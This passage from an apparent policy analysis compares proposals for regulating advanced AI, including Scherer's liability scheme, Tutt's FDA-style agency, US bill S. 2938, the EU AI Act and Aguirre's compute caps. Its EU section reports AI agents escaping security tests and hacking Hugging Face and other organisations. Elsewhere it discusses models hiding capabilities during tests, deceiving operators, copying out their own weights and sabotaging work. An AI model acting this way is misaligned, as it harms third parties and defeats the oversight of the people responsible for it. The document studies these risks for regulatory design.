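| What a victim must prove | Negligence in design, manufacture or operation | That the system caused the harm |
| Who pays | Whoever was negligent | Any firm in the chain can owe the full amount, and must then recover shares from the others |
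| If the firms are insolvent | The victim can claim from a fund that the agency runs | Scherer provides no fund |

If a hospital uses an uncertified system that misdiagnoses a patient, and the developer has gone bankrupt, joint and several liability lets the patient recover the whole loss from the hospital or the distributor, even if both were careful. Hospitals and distributors would therefore have a strong reason to insist on certified products, which might push developers to seek certification more than their own fear of lawsuits would.

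If someone modified a system after certification, a judge would hold a hearing before trial to determine when the product departed from the certified version. Firms that handled it before then would keep the milder rule, and those that handled it afterwards would face strict liability. A developer would lose its protection if it sold to distributors without a licence that forbade modification. This licence requirement works for a packaged product, but a company that publishes its model's weights for anyone to download has no practical way to stop people changing them.

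Shavell's point about judgment-proof firms also gives an estimate of what a certificate is worth to a developer. With H and A again standing for the harm and the firm's assets, let p be the chance that the system causes the harm, and let s and n be the chances that the firm has to pay under strict liability and under negligence. If certification does not change the system itself, it saves the firm, on average,

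p × (s − n) × min(H, A).

A firm with $10 billion in assets might build a system with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. If certification cuts the firm's chance of having to pay after such a disaster by 50 percentage points, it saves the firm $5 million on average. It would save $500 million if the firm could pay for the whole loss. A firm that faced more than $5 million in testing costs and delay would save money by skipping certification, even though the public has far more at stake. The incentive to certify is therefore too weak for the largest disasters, unless distributors and customers also have large assets.

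Scherer preferred liability to a power to ban because he feared that bans would stifle innovation, but he accepted that compulsory approval might be necessary if AI truly posed a catastrophic risk. His proposed testing rules are also outdated. He suggested that they might bar pre-certification tests on systems above a certain level of computing power, which would leave no lawful way to test a frontier model without facing strict liability.

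### Tutt's approval before sale

*An FDA for Algorithms* (Tutt, 2017) proposes an agency modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a new drug before a company can sell it. The proposed agency would approve certain complex and dangerous algorithms only if the developer showed that they were safe and effective for their intended use and that it had taken satisfactory measures against misuse.

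Most software would need no approval. Tutt sketched a scale from Type 0, a fixed set of instructions, to Type 4, an algorithm that can repeatedly improve itself. Type 2 algorithms are too opaque to predict or explain easily. Type 3 algorithms can pass a Turing test, meaning a human judge cannot tell their conversation from a person's. Tutt treated this as the sign that a machine had reached human intelligence, but it has turned out to be a poor proxy for AGI, since chatbots can pass versions of the test and fail at work that people find easy.

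The agency could also use milder tools. It might set design standards, require companies to disclose how an algorithm works and what errors it tends to make, or help settle how coders, distributors and users share liability. It could also attach conditions to its approval, such as limiting a driving system to highways. Tutt wanted one federal agency to do all this because the same algorithm could one day drive a car and fly an aeroplane. Separate regulators for cars and aircraft might reach opposite conclusions about it and would not learn from each other's mistakes. Leaving regulation to fifty separate states would make the inconsistency worse.

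His clearest example of a safety standard is for self-driving cars. The developer would have to show with 95% confidence that its software is involved in fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, a figure he based on human driving in 2012. If the cars had no fatal accidents at all during testing, a standard statistical calculation gives the distance they would need to cover:

−ln(0.05) / 1.13 × 100 million ≈ 265 million miles.

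Measuring a self-driving car's fatal accident rate through test driving is expensive but possible, especially if simulations can replace some of the driving. It works because fatal accidents are common enough to count and each one does limited damage. No comparable trial could show that an AGI has less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a global catastrophe, since testers could not put it through millions of dangerous situations and count the disasters. An agency would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether the model has capabilities that would make a disaster possible.

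### From articles to bills

The idea reached a much larger audience on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate committee that the United States needed a new agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke licences. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, echoed the call a few days later, according to Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation* (2023).

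In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published a model bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. It would create a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration and sort AI systems into four tiers, from low concern to extremely high concern. Developers of the more worrying systems would need permits, including permits to train them, so officials could intervene before a dangerous model existed. Developers of narrow tools such as fraud detectors could use a quick exemption form. Companies would report dealings in high-performance AI chips, which would help officials find large undeclared training runs. In an emergency, the government could suspend AI work that posed a major security risk.

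The model bill goes well beyond Tutt's proposal, which deals mainly with products about to reach the market. The drawback of acting so early is that officials would have to judge many models on little evidence. The bill was a draft for legislators to adopt and had no legal force.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a narrower proposal, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), on 29 September 2025. It would set up a testing programme at the Department of Energy within 90 days of becoming law. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still listed it as a proposal in February 2026. The bill will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it is enacted before then. Other US bills propose a Department of Artificial Intelligence or an Under Secretary for AI Security, and the EU already has an AI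 Office.

The bill applies to any system trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anyone who designs, owns or substantially modifies such a system for commercial use counts as a developer, and so does a company that has only taken steps to start the training run. Developers must take part in the programme and, on request, give the Secretary of Energy the system's code, training data, weights and design details. Government testers, including "red teams" that imitate skilled attackers, would then look for signs that the system might escape human control, help a foreign adversary build a weapon, threaten critical infrastructure or deceive its operators.

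Nobody may release a covered system without complying with these duties, and publishing its weights counts as a release. The fine is at least $1 million for each day of violation. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* (2025) judged this high enough to hurt even the largest companies. At the minimum rate, though, a full year of violation would cost $365 million, less than 2% of revenue for a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue. Such a company might decide to pay if it expected to gain a large market share by releasing early. The bill sets no maximum, so the deterrent effect would depend largely on how far the fines exceeded the minimum.

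S. 2938 would require developers to take part in evaluation and hand over the materials, but it would not let the department reject a model or set a safety standard that models must meet. The department would send the developer a formal report and could recommend ways to contain the risks, but the developer could still lawfully release a model that had done badly. The bill also does not clearly require testing to finish before release. It is therefore much weaker than the drug-style approval that press coverage suggested.

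The duty to participate begins early enough for officials to examine an unreleased model. But the bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody, so a company could also keep using a worrying model for its own research while it cooperated with the testers.

The department's findings are supposed to lead to a stronger law. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including licensing requirements and possibly a new agency. The Secretary would have to update the plan every year. If artificial superintelligence seemed likely to arise, the department would also have to propose ways of preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization". The bill's definition of superintelligence includes systems that only match human performance across most domains, if they can also act autonomously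 for long periods and potentially modify themselves to escape control, so some systems that most researchers would call AGI would qualify. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

### Capture and scarce expertise

Critics of a single agency worry about capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it supervises. Altman's support for licensing did not reassure them, since a large company can afford lawyers and safety tests that a small rival cannot. AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA* warns that oversight modeled on drug regulation could also turn into "check-box certification" and distract officials from enforcing existing law. A company might treat a certificate as proof that it had done enough, even if the test was out of date.

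Tutt conceded the danger but replied that the likely alternative was incoherence and inaction. Dividing the work among the states would not necessarily help, because well-funded companies can lobby fifty legislatures more easily than consumer groups can. He also noted that if two agencies share responsibility, an industry has to win over both. His preferred model was the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which then had a single director whom the president could not freely dismiss. The Supreme Court held this protection unconstitutional in 2020, and later litigation has put the independence of multi-member commissions in doubt as well. Congress may therefore be unable to protect an AI regulator from political pressure just by designating it independent.

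Some safeguards do not depend on the director's job security. S. 2938 calls for independent third-party assessments and blind evaluations where feasible, which would make it harder for a developer to get lenient treatment from a friendly official. Publishing the results would help too, but some of the tests would be classified, so outsiders would have to trust the department's account of them.

The agency would also have to recruit people who can earn far more in industry. Scherer thought this would be hardest in a technology's early years, when the researchers who build it may be the only ones able to assess it. Even a good team's expertise can become less useful if the field changes direction, since an expert in computer vision may know little about language models. Calo hoped that the prestige of the work and a decent salary would attract talented engineers. Hawley and Blumenthal would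 use the Department of Energy, which already has some, runs some of the world's most powerful supercomputers and has long experience of secret national security research. This seems a better short-term solution than starting an agency from nothing. The department would still need to hire people who can tell whether a model is hiding its abilities, since that takes different expertise from supercomputing or nuclear weapons.

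### Delay and the courts

US agencies generally have to analyse a proposed rule, submit it for White House review and invite public comments before they adopt it. By the time they finish, the product it covers may have caused harm or become obsolete. Scherer would let his proposed agency change its testing rules at once and take comments afterwards. He kept the full process for the definition of AI, which Congress would have to ratify.

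Hawley and Blumenthal made a similar choice. The Secretary of Energy could propose a replacement for the 10^26 threshold, but it would take effect only after both houses of Congress passed a joint resolution and, normally, the president signed it. This would stop an official from quietly extending the law to small companies or weakening it as a favour to large ones. But if developers learned to build dangerous models with 10^25 operations, the law would not cover those models until Congress acted. A compromise would let the Secretary lower the threshold temporarily but require congressional approval for a permanent change, much as the director-general could change the limits for 30 days under the 2025 draft treaty.

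An agency's rules must also survive in court, and this has become harder. Under Chevron deference, a doctrine named after a 1984 Supreme Court case, judges had to accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. The court overruled Chevron on 28 June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, so judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. They may still give weight to an agency's expertise, but only as far as they find its reasoning persuasive.

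LawAI's *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* (2024), published before the ruling that ended Chevron, illustrates the effect of deference with a dispute about electric motors. Congress had let the Department of Energy set efficiency standards for "small electric motors", and manufacturers argued that a motor of between one and three horsepower was not small. The department won because the court found the phrase ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable. Without Chevron, the court would have decided which reading was best, and the manufacturers would have had a better chance. Similar disputes are likely over AI, because officials often have to apply old statutes to systems that the drafters could not have foreseen.

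The 2024 ruling still allows Congress to solve much of the problem by giving an agency explicit discretion. LawAI points out that if a statute tells the Secretary of Commerce to decide what counts as a "frontier model", a judge only has to ask whether the decision falls within the power that Congress granted. S. 2938 avoids part of the problem in another way, because its threshold of 10^26 operations leaves little to interpret and any new definition would itself be a law. But the bill does not explain when someone who adapts an existing model has "substantially" modified it. A company that fine-tunes another developer's model could challenge the department's answer to that question, and the judge would not have to defer to its answer.

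### How far the drug analogy holds

Tutt's best evidence for his agency is the FDA's history. A 1906 law set standards for purity and labelling, but companies could still sell most medicines without testing them. In 1937 a Tennessee manufacturer dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical used as antifreeze, to make it taste better to children. More than 100 people died, and Congress responded in 1938 with a law that authorised review of drugs before sale. Tutt hoped legislators could learn from this and create an AI agency before a comparable disaster.

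Requiring approval can also do harm, because patients can die while they wait for a useful drug. Tomas Philipson and colleagues tried to measure the benefits and harms of faster approval in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (2008). They studied a 1992 law and its renewal, under which drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers and decide sooner. They estimated that faster access to new drugs saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. To find the most harm the extra speed could have done, they looked at drugs that companies submitted in this period and later withdrew for safety reasons. They put this loss at no more than 56,000 years of life, so by their estimates the benefits were at least two and a half times the harm.

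The result supports funding enough reviewers at an AI agency, and perhaps charging developers for them, although such fees risk making the agency lenient. The study compared faster review with slower review, not with an unregulated market, so it does not show that drug approval is unnecessary. Its balance of benefits and harms also may not carry over to AI, because no agency can recall published model weights the way the FDA can have a harmful drug taken off the shelves.

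Tutt bases the comparison on opacity, where it is strongest. Scientists often cannot predict a drug's effects from its chemistry, so they have to test it, and the same is true of large AI models. The comparison is weaker on what the regulator approves. A drug is a fixed substance that treats a named disease, while a general-purpose model has no single intended use, its developer may update it every few weeks, and customers can connect it to new tools. It is therefore hard to say what "safe and effective for its intended use" would mean for an AGI. Unlike a drug, a model may also behave better during a test than afterwards, so S. 2938 includes attempts to hide capabilities among the behaviours its testers would look for.

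Monitoring after release is therefore more important. Daniel Ho of Stanford University, quoted in Biometric Update, wants adverse events to be reported in addition to pre-release testing, so that officials can learn from problems the tests missed. The FDA has collected such reports for decades. S. 2938 provides for annual updates to Congress but no standing system for reporting incidents.

The FDA is struggling despite its experience. Daniel Aaron's *The Fall of FDA Review* (2023) describes an agency in crisis after a series of scandals, including contaminated baby formula, and questions whether it is equipped for its task. But the FDA regulates about a quarter of the US economy, so a small agency that supervised only a few frontier developers would have a more manageable job.

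The FDA's power over drug trials may be a better model for AGI than its power over sales. Before a company gives a new drug to its first human volunteers, it must normally send the FDA its plans and wait 30 days, during which the agency can stop the trial. An equivalent for AI would let officials stop a developer from using a new model internally until they had seen its safety plan. S. 2938 does not give officials this power, and the approval Tutt proposes would apply only when a developer wanted to deploy or sell its system. The Center for AI Policy's training permits are closer to this, because a developer would need one before training a model.

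## The European Union's AI Act

None of the American proposals for an AI agency had become law by December 2026, but the European Union already had a regulator operating under a binding statute, the AI Act of 2024. The Act does not mention AGI, but an AGI could come under its rules on general-purpose models, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces through its AI Office. Developers must assess and reduce their models' risks, and the Commission can intervene if they do this badly. The rules do not require a licence to train or release a model.

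### From uses to models

The Commission's first draft, in April 2021, regulated AI according to its use. For example, a system that screens job applicants could face strict duties, while a spam filter would not (Uuk, 2026, *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*).

In *Regulating Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2022), Tobias Mahler, a law professor at the University of Oslo, considered whether EU policy at that stage was relevant to AGI. He discussed the concern that an AGI might improve itself repeatedly until it became superintelligent, which could make it a significant power in society. But he regarded such scenarios as highly controversial and uncertain, and thought lawmakers should prioritize existing narrow AI.

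The 2021 draft suited AGI badly because it regulated AI systems according to their intended purpose. If one system could screen applicants, filter spam and design the next generation of AI, its legal treatment would depend on which of these purposes its developer named, and AI research was not on the list of high-risk uses. The Future of Life Institute, where Uuk works, warned about general-purpose AI in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. The European Parliament proposed separate duties for the underlying models in June 2023, and negotiators settled the final version that December. These duties apply regardless of how customers use the models.

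Apart from some outright bans, the EU has ended up regulating in the opposite order from the one Mahler recommended. The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Amendments have since postponed the rules for high-risk uses to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

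### How a model comes to pose systemic risk

The Act puts its strictest duties on models "with systemic risk". A model enters this category as follows:

1. It must first be a general-purpose model, meaning that it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build it into other products. Any AGI that consisted of a single model would easily qualify.
2. It must have "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this if training took more than 10^25 operations in total, under European Commission's *Article 51*.
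3. The provider, roughly the company that puts the model on the market under its own name, must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting this condition or learning that it will. The text is in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*.
4. The provider may try to rebut the presumption by showing that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The argument must rest on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can reject it.
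5. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It considers the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results and the model's reach in the EU market, among other criteria that *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) sets out.

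Because a developer can calculate its training compute in advance, the duty to notify the Commission may arise before the model exists. The Commission could also designate strong models trained with less compute than the threshold for the presumption, such as DeepSeek-V3. It would have to find out about such a model first, since a provider has no duty to notify it of a model without high-impact capabilities.

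The threshold is easier to change than the one in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. The Commission can amend it through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. The Commission's guidelines also address when someone who modifies another company's model takes on the duties of a provider, which the American bill leaves open. They suggest that this happens when the modification uses more than one third of the compute that went into the original. For a model that took 3 × 10^25 operations, a modifier would have to use more than 10^25. Hardly anyone would use that much, so someone who strips the safeguards from a downloadable model with a little fine-tuning would normally have no duties as its provider.

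### The duties and the code of practice

Every provider of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Most must also write technical documentation and give information to companies that build on the model. A provider of a model with systemic risk must also test it, including by simulating attacks, reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Dipshan notes in *‘General Purpose’ AI Providers Must Now Comply With EU AI Act* that models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

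Loss of control is one of the risks the legislators had in mind. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) lists "unintended issues of control over autonomous general-purpose AI models" among its examples of systemic risk. The Act does not explain how to measure this risk or how much of it is tolerable. Those details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document of July 2025 that providers can use to demonstrate compliance.

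The code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible causes include deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in its goals, and a model's ability to improve AI by itself. Signatories must always analyse this risk, along with those of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They define levels of risk in advance, test which level a model has reached, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable with a margin for error. If it is not, they must not go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model until they have reduced the risk. They also commit to guarding against a model that copies its own weights out of the company or sabotages its work. If a model does copy its weights out, they have five days to send the AI Office an initial report.

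On paper, this comes closer to regulating AGI than anything else now in force in Europe. Its weakness is that each company defines its own risk levels and decides what counts as acceptable. Outside evaluators and the AI Office can question the decision, but they depend on the company for most of their evidence. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders that complained that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations. The letter asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results.

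Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). A company that refuses to sign must still meet its duties under the Act, but it can choose another way to do so.

### The Commission's powers and their first use

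The duties applied for a year without penalties. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from providers and evaluate their models itself if the documents are insufficient. It can order a provider to reduce a risk, and it can restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

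The evaluation power means the Commission no longer has to rely on companies to grant access voluntarily. As of May 2026, OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a model, but talks with Anthropic had not reached that stage, according to KFGO. The Commission is also building its own secure test environments, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported.

For a developer with $20 billion in turnover, the largest possible fine is $600 million. The alternative maximum of €15 million applies only to companies with less than €500 million in turnover, so a well-funded laboratory with almost no sales would pay no more than that. Withdrawal from the market would not deter such a laboratory much either if it had nothing to sell yet.

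The first test came from a series of incidents that summer. OpenAI agents escaped a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had hacked three organisations during tests. According to Foo (2026), officials said on 31 July that both companies had told the Commission before the news became public.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. One set asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, dates the requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act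 Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had already reported them on 26 August.

*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said on 11 September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists that both companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. She said it had learned of some cases from the press and that the companies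 did not always know what their agents were doing. A duty to report incidents cannot work for those a company has not noticed.

In December the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, though these might slip to January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. It had announced no fine or recall over the incidents. Four months is a short time for a competition-style investigation, but a frontier AI developer may replace a model before the Commission finishes investigating it. Political pressure may slow the Commission further. President Trump had warned the EU that it would pay "a very big price" after it announced an €890 million fine against Google under another law.

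### Models that stay inside the company

The investigation also exposed uncertainty about whether the Act covers models that their developers use only internally. OpenAI's technical report attributed the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face attack to one such research model.

The argument that the Act does not cover unreleased models rests on three definitions taken together, as a commentary in Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) explains. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A provider is someone who places a model on the market, which means supplying it for the first time for distribution or use in the EU. A company that never supplies a model to anyone can therefore argue that there is no general-purpose model and no provider, and so no duty to test the model or report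 what it does. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a separate clause exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and that lawyers quoted in the press have argued that this puts the summer's tests outside the Act.

Others read the Act more broadly. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope because it stays in-house. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four readings of the Act's scope that would cover internal use and tests them against the exemptions. The text of the Act gives such readings some support. For AI systems, as opposed to models, the Act applies when a company puts a system into service in the EU "for own use", so a sale is not always necessary.

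The Commission's guidelines also support applying the Act to models used only inside a company. They treat a model's life cycle as starting with its large pre-training run and continuing through all later development, as Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) notes. If a company sells one version of a model in Europe and keeps a more capable version for its researchers, both may count as the same model. The Act also requires providers to address risks from both the development and the release of a model. This is probably the Commission's best argument, but it fails if the internal model comes from a new pre-training run and the company never releases anything based on it.

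A recital, one of the explanatory passages that guide judges, excludes a company's own model from the duties if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect anyone's rights. If a developer used an unreleased AGI to write the code for its next commercial model, it could call this internal research, while the Commission could reply that the work is essential to a product. No court has decided the point. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) identifies autonomous AI research as one of the most consequential internal uses, so the law is unclear about a use in which an AGI might first have major effects.

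The testing exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Agents that escape from a simulation and attack a real company are acting in the real world, but their developer did not intend to test them there. Bloomberg's sources suggested treating the incidents instead as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That would let the Commission examine the company's precautions without having to call the escape a test.

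Reporting has a similar gap. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack but that future incidents may not be reportable. The Act's definition of a serious incident requires harm, such as a death, damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. If engineers stopped an escaped model before it did any damage, the Act might not entitle the AI Office to a report, even though such a near miss could be its most useful warning.

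### Military projects and developers outside the EU

The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private contractor runs them. If a company sells a model to both the public and an army, the Act still covers the model's civilian use. A government that built an AGI solely for its intelligence service would be exempt, much as it would be under the Council of Europe convention. The EU could not easily have closed this gap, because its treaties leave national security to the member states.

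Foreign companies must comply if they offer their models in the EU, wherever they train them. Mondaq's *AI Act Beyond The EU* puts the market at about 450 million people, which gives a commercial developer a strong reason to accept the rules. A developer can avoid them by clearly excluding the EU from its distribution. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that then builds the model into a product for European customers takes on the provider's duties. This gives those customers some protection, but the company may know little about how the developer trained the model and cannot fix faults in it.

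A laboratory that served only its home market or its own researchers could stay outside the Act. If its model attacked a European hospital over the internet, the Commission would have no sales to restrict. National authorities would have to rely on ordinary hacking laws and help from the laboratory's home government.

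## Limits on computing power combined with strict liability

A regulator that can only withdraw a model from the market has little power over a laboratory that sells nothing there. But that laboratory still needs chips, which a government can count. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, based a legal design on this fact in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2024), which he revised in March 2025 and renamed *Keep the Future Human*. The current version would cap the computation behind an AI system, make companies pay for any harm that the most dangerous systems cause, and require more official approval as the danger rises. The essay contains no statutory text, and no government has adopted the design.

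### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre takes the letters of AGI to stand for autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system is strongly autonomous if it can carry out complex, multi-step tasks with little human oversight. It is strongly general if it can do many things it was not specifically trained to do and can learn new ones. It is strongly intelligent if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best, which must cover a broad range if the system is general.

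People keep some control over a system that lacks any one of the three properties. If a system cannot act by itself, a person has to carry out its suggestions and can refuse. A narrow system stays within a known field, and an expert can catch a weak system's mistakes. A system with all three properties could pursue a plan in almost any field without anyone approving the steps, and it might be more capable than the people trying to stop it. Aguirre therefore wants the legal burden to increase as a system combines more of the properties, much as the law imposes strict liability on firms that transport explosives or poisons. He admits that the properties are hard to separate.

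### Counting the computation

The caps require an agreed method for counting operations, which Aguirre would have a standards body write. Developers would report to a regulator on every model that exceeds 10^25 operations in training or 10^18 operations per second in use. They could submit good-faith quarterly estimates at first, but would eventually have to attach cryptographic proof of the totals to each output.

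Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* define a model's total computation as all computation that could have affected its output, including data preparation. A developer that fine-tunes a model adds the new computation to the original total. A developer that trains a small model on a larger one's answers also counts the larger one's training. These two rules close two of the gaps in ordinary compute thresholds. If a company uses 8 × 10^26 operations to train a large model and 3 × 10^26 to train a small model on its answers, the small model counts as 1.1 × 10^27, which is over Aguirre's cap.

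Two exclusions might create new loopholes. The count stops wherever a person has made a significant change to the input, so a company could argue that its staff had edited machine-written training data enough to reset the total. The count also excludes trial models that people decide to discard. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimated that OpenAI used most of its 2024 research and development compute for research and experiments, not final training runs. A developer could use more compute than the cap allows while learning how to train a model, then report only the last run.

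### The two caps

| | Total computation | Running speed |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report | Above 10^25 operations | Above 10^18 operations a second |
| Safe harbour for small systems | Below 10^26 at most | Below 10^19 a second at most |
| Ban | Above 10^27 | Above 10^20 a second |

The 2024 essay used a training limit of 10^25 operations, roughly the scale of OpenAI's GPT-4. Aguirre raised the limit to 10^27 in the revision because no system at the time had been trained with that many operations. He accepts that better evidence could justify a higher or lower number.

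The speed cap matches Aguirre's estimate of how fast o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, would have to run to keep pace with a person. The model probably used between 10^21 and 10^22 operations on each puzzle in the ARC-AGI test, which competent people solve in 10 to 100 seconds. To match them, it would have needed about 10^20 operations a second. Aguirre worries about speed because people cannot supervise a system that works too fast for them to follow. He compares this to running a company in which everyone else works a hundred times faster than the chief executive.

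However, models using the same number of operations a second can think at different speeds. By Aguirre's own figures, the original GPT-4 needed only about 3 × 10^15 operations a second to match human speed. Under the cap, a model that needed equally few operations could work about 30,000 times as fast as a person.

It is also unclear how the speed rule applies to ordinary chatbots. Its definition is based on the computation behind a single series of outputs, but Aguirre suggests using the cluster's total speed as an approximation. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips performs about 10^20 operations a second. If it served a million unrelated conversations, the provider would be at the limit under the approximation. It would be below the limit under the definition, because one customer's conversation has no effect on another's. A statute should follow the definition and count agents as one system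 only if they work together.

Aguirre treats the caps as a backstop against superintelligence. He relies mainly on liability and licensing to regulate AGI, because he thinks a system below the caps could still do serious damage unless they were quite low.

### Liability and safe harbours

Legislators would declare that building or operating a system with all three properties is an "abnormally dangerous" activity. The developer and any company that hosted the system would face strict, joint and several liability. End users would be exempt from this rule. Aguirre thinks ordinary fault-based liability is too weak because fault is hard to trace when many companies contribute to a system that none of them fully understands. Lawsuits also take years and may end in a payment too small to matter to a rich company.

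Aguirre would therefore make executives and board members personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. The prospect of prison can deter a director even if the company cannot pay damages. But prosecutors would have to prove serious fault, and Aguirre himself argues that fault in these systems is hard to trace. Judges could also order a developer to stop training or running a system that endangered the public, before an accident happens. Because these rules apply to creating and operating a system, they cover internal use, which the EU's Act may not.

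A developer returns to fault-based liability if it qualifies for any one of five safe harbours:

- The system is small, meaning that its computation is at least ten times below both caps.
- It is weak, performing below expert level at its intended tasks.
- It is narrow, with a fixed and limited set of tasks.
- It is passive, and would remain so after modest modification.
- It is safe, secure and controllable, as shown by mathematical proof or by a risk analysis that finds negligible expected harm.

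For most of these conditions, the developer must write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system meets the condition. An agency, or an auditor credentialed by one, must then approve the safety case. A developer that relies on the system's small size only has to supply credible estimates of the system's computation.

That exception is a serious weakness. Anyone who built a full AGI with fewer than 10^26 operations could escape strict liability by filing a calculation of the total, whatever the system could do. Legislators could fix this by denying the exception to systems that are strong in all three properties.

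Aguirre would start with liability because legislators can clarify it before anyone has written detailed safety standards. He notes that the EU's AI Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to law. But in *How to not build AGI*, from *Keep the Future Human*, he concludes that liability is the wrong tool for preventing large-scale risks to the public, and that AI will eventually need a regulator with licensing powers. Compliance with the regulator's rules could then replace the original safe harbours. Aguirre's licences would be compulsory, whereas Scherer's scheme would let a developer skip certification and accept strict liability.

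### The tiers applied to three systems

| Tier | System | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | No requirement | No requirement |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | No requirement | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on risk and use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with the national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
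| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk of major harm, plus features such as a kill switch that nobody can remove |
| RT-4 | Above either compute cap | Ban | Ban |

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, clearly belongs in RT-1 because it does only one task and takes no action, even though it performs at expert level. Its developer would need no permission to train it. Training it also took about a hundred-thousandth of the compute used for GPT-4. A narrow model that gave expert help with dangerous viruses would also be in RT-1, so Aguirre adds that especially risky uses should move a system to a higher tier.

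A general chatbot is harder to classify. The appendixes list GPT-4 as general but neither autonomous nor expert, which puts it in RT-1. They list o3 as strongly intelligent, so a comparable chatbot that only answered questions would be in RT-2. However, a system also counts as autonomous if someone can easily make it autonomous. Companies now routinely connect their chatbots to web browsers and coding tools, so a regulator could put most leading chatbots in RT-3.

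An autonomous general agent that matched experts across many fields would clearly be in RT-3. Whether the agents of late 2026 fit that description is debatable. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November test of Anthropic's Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A developer could cite this result to argue for RT-2, where it would only have to register before training. The regulator would also have to choose the tier before the model existed, using a forecast based on earlier models and the size of the planned run.

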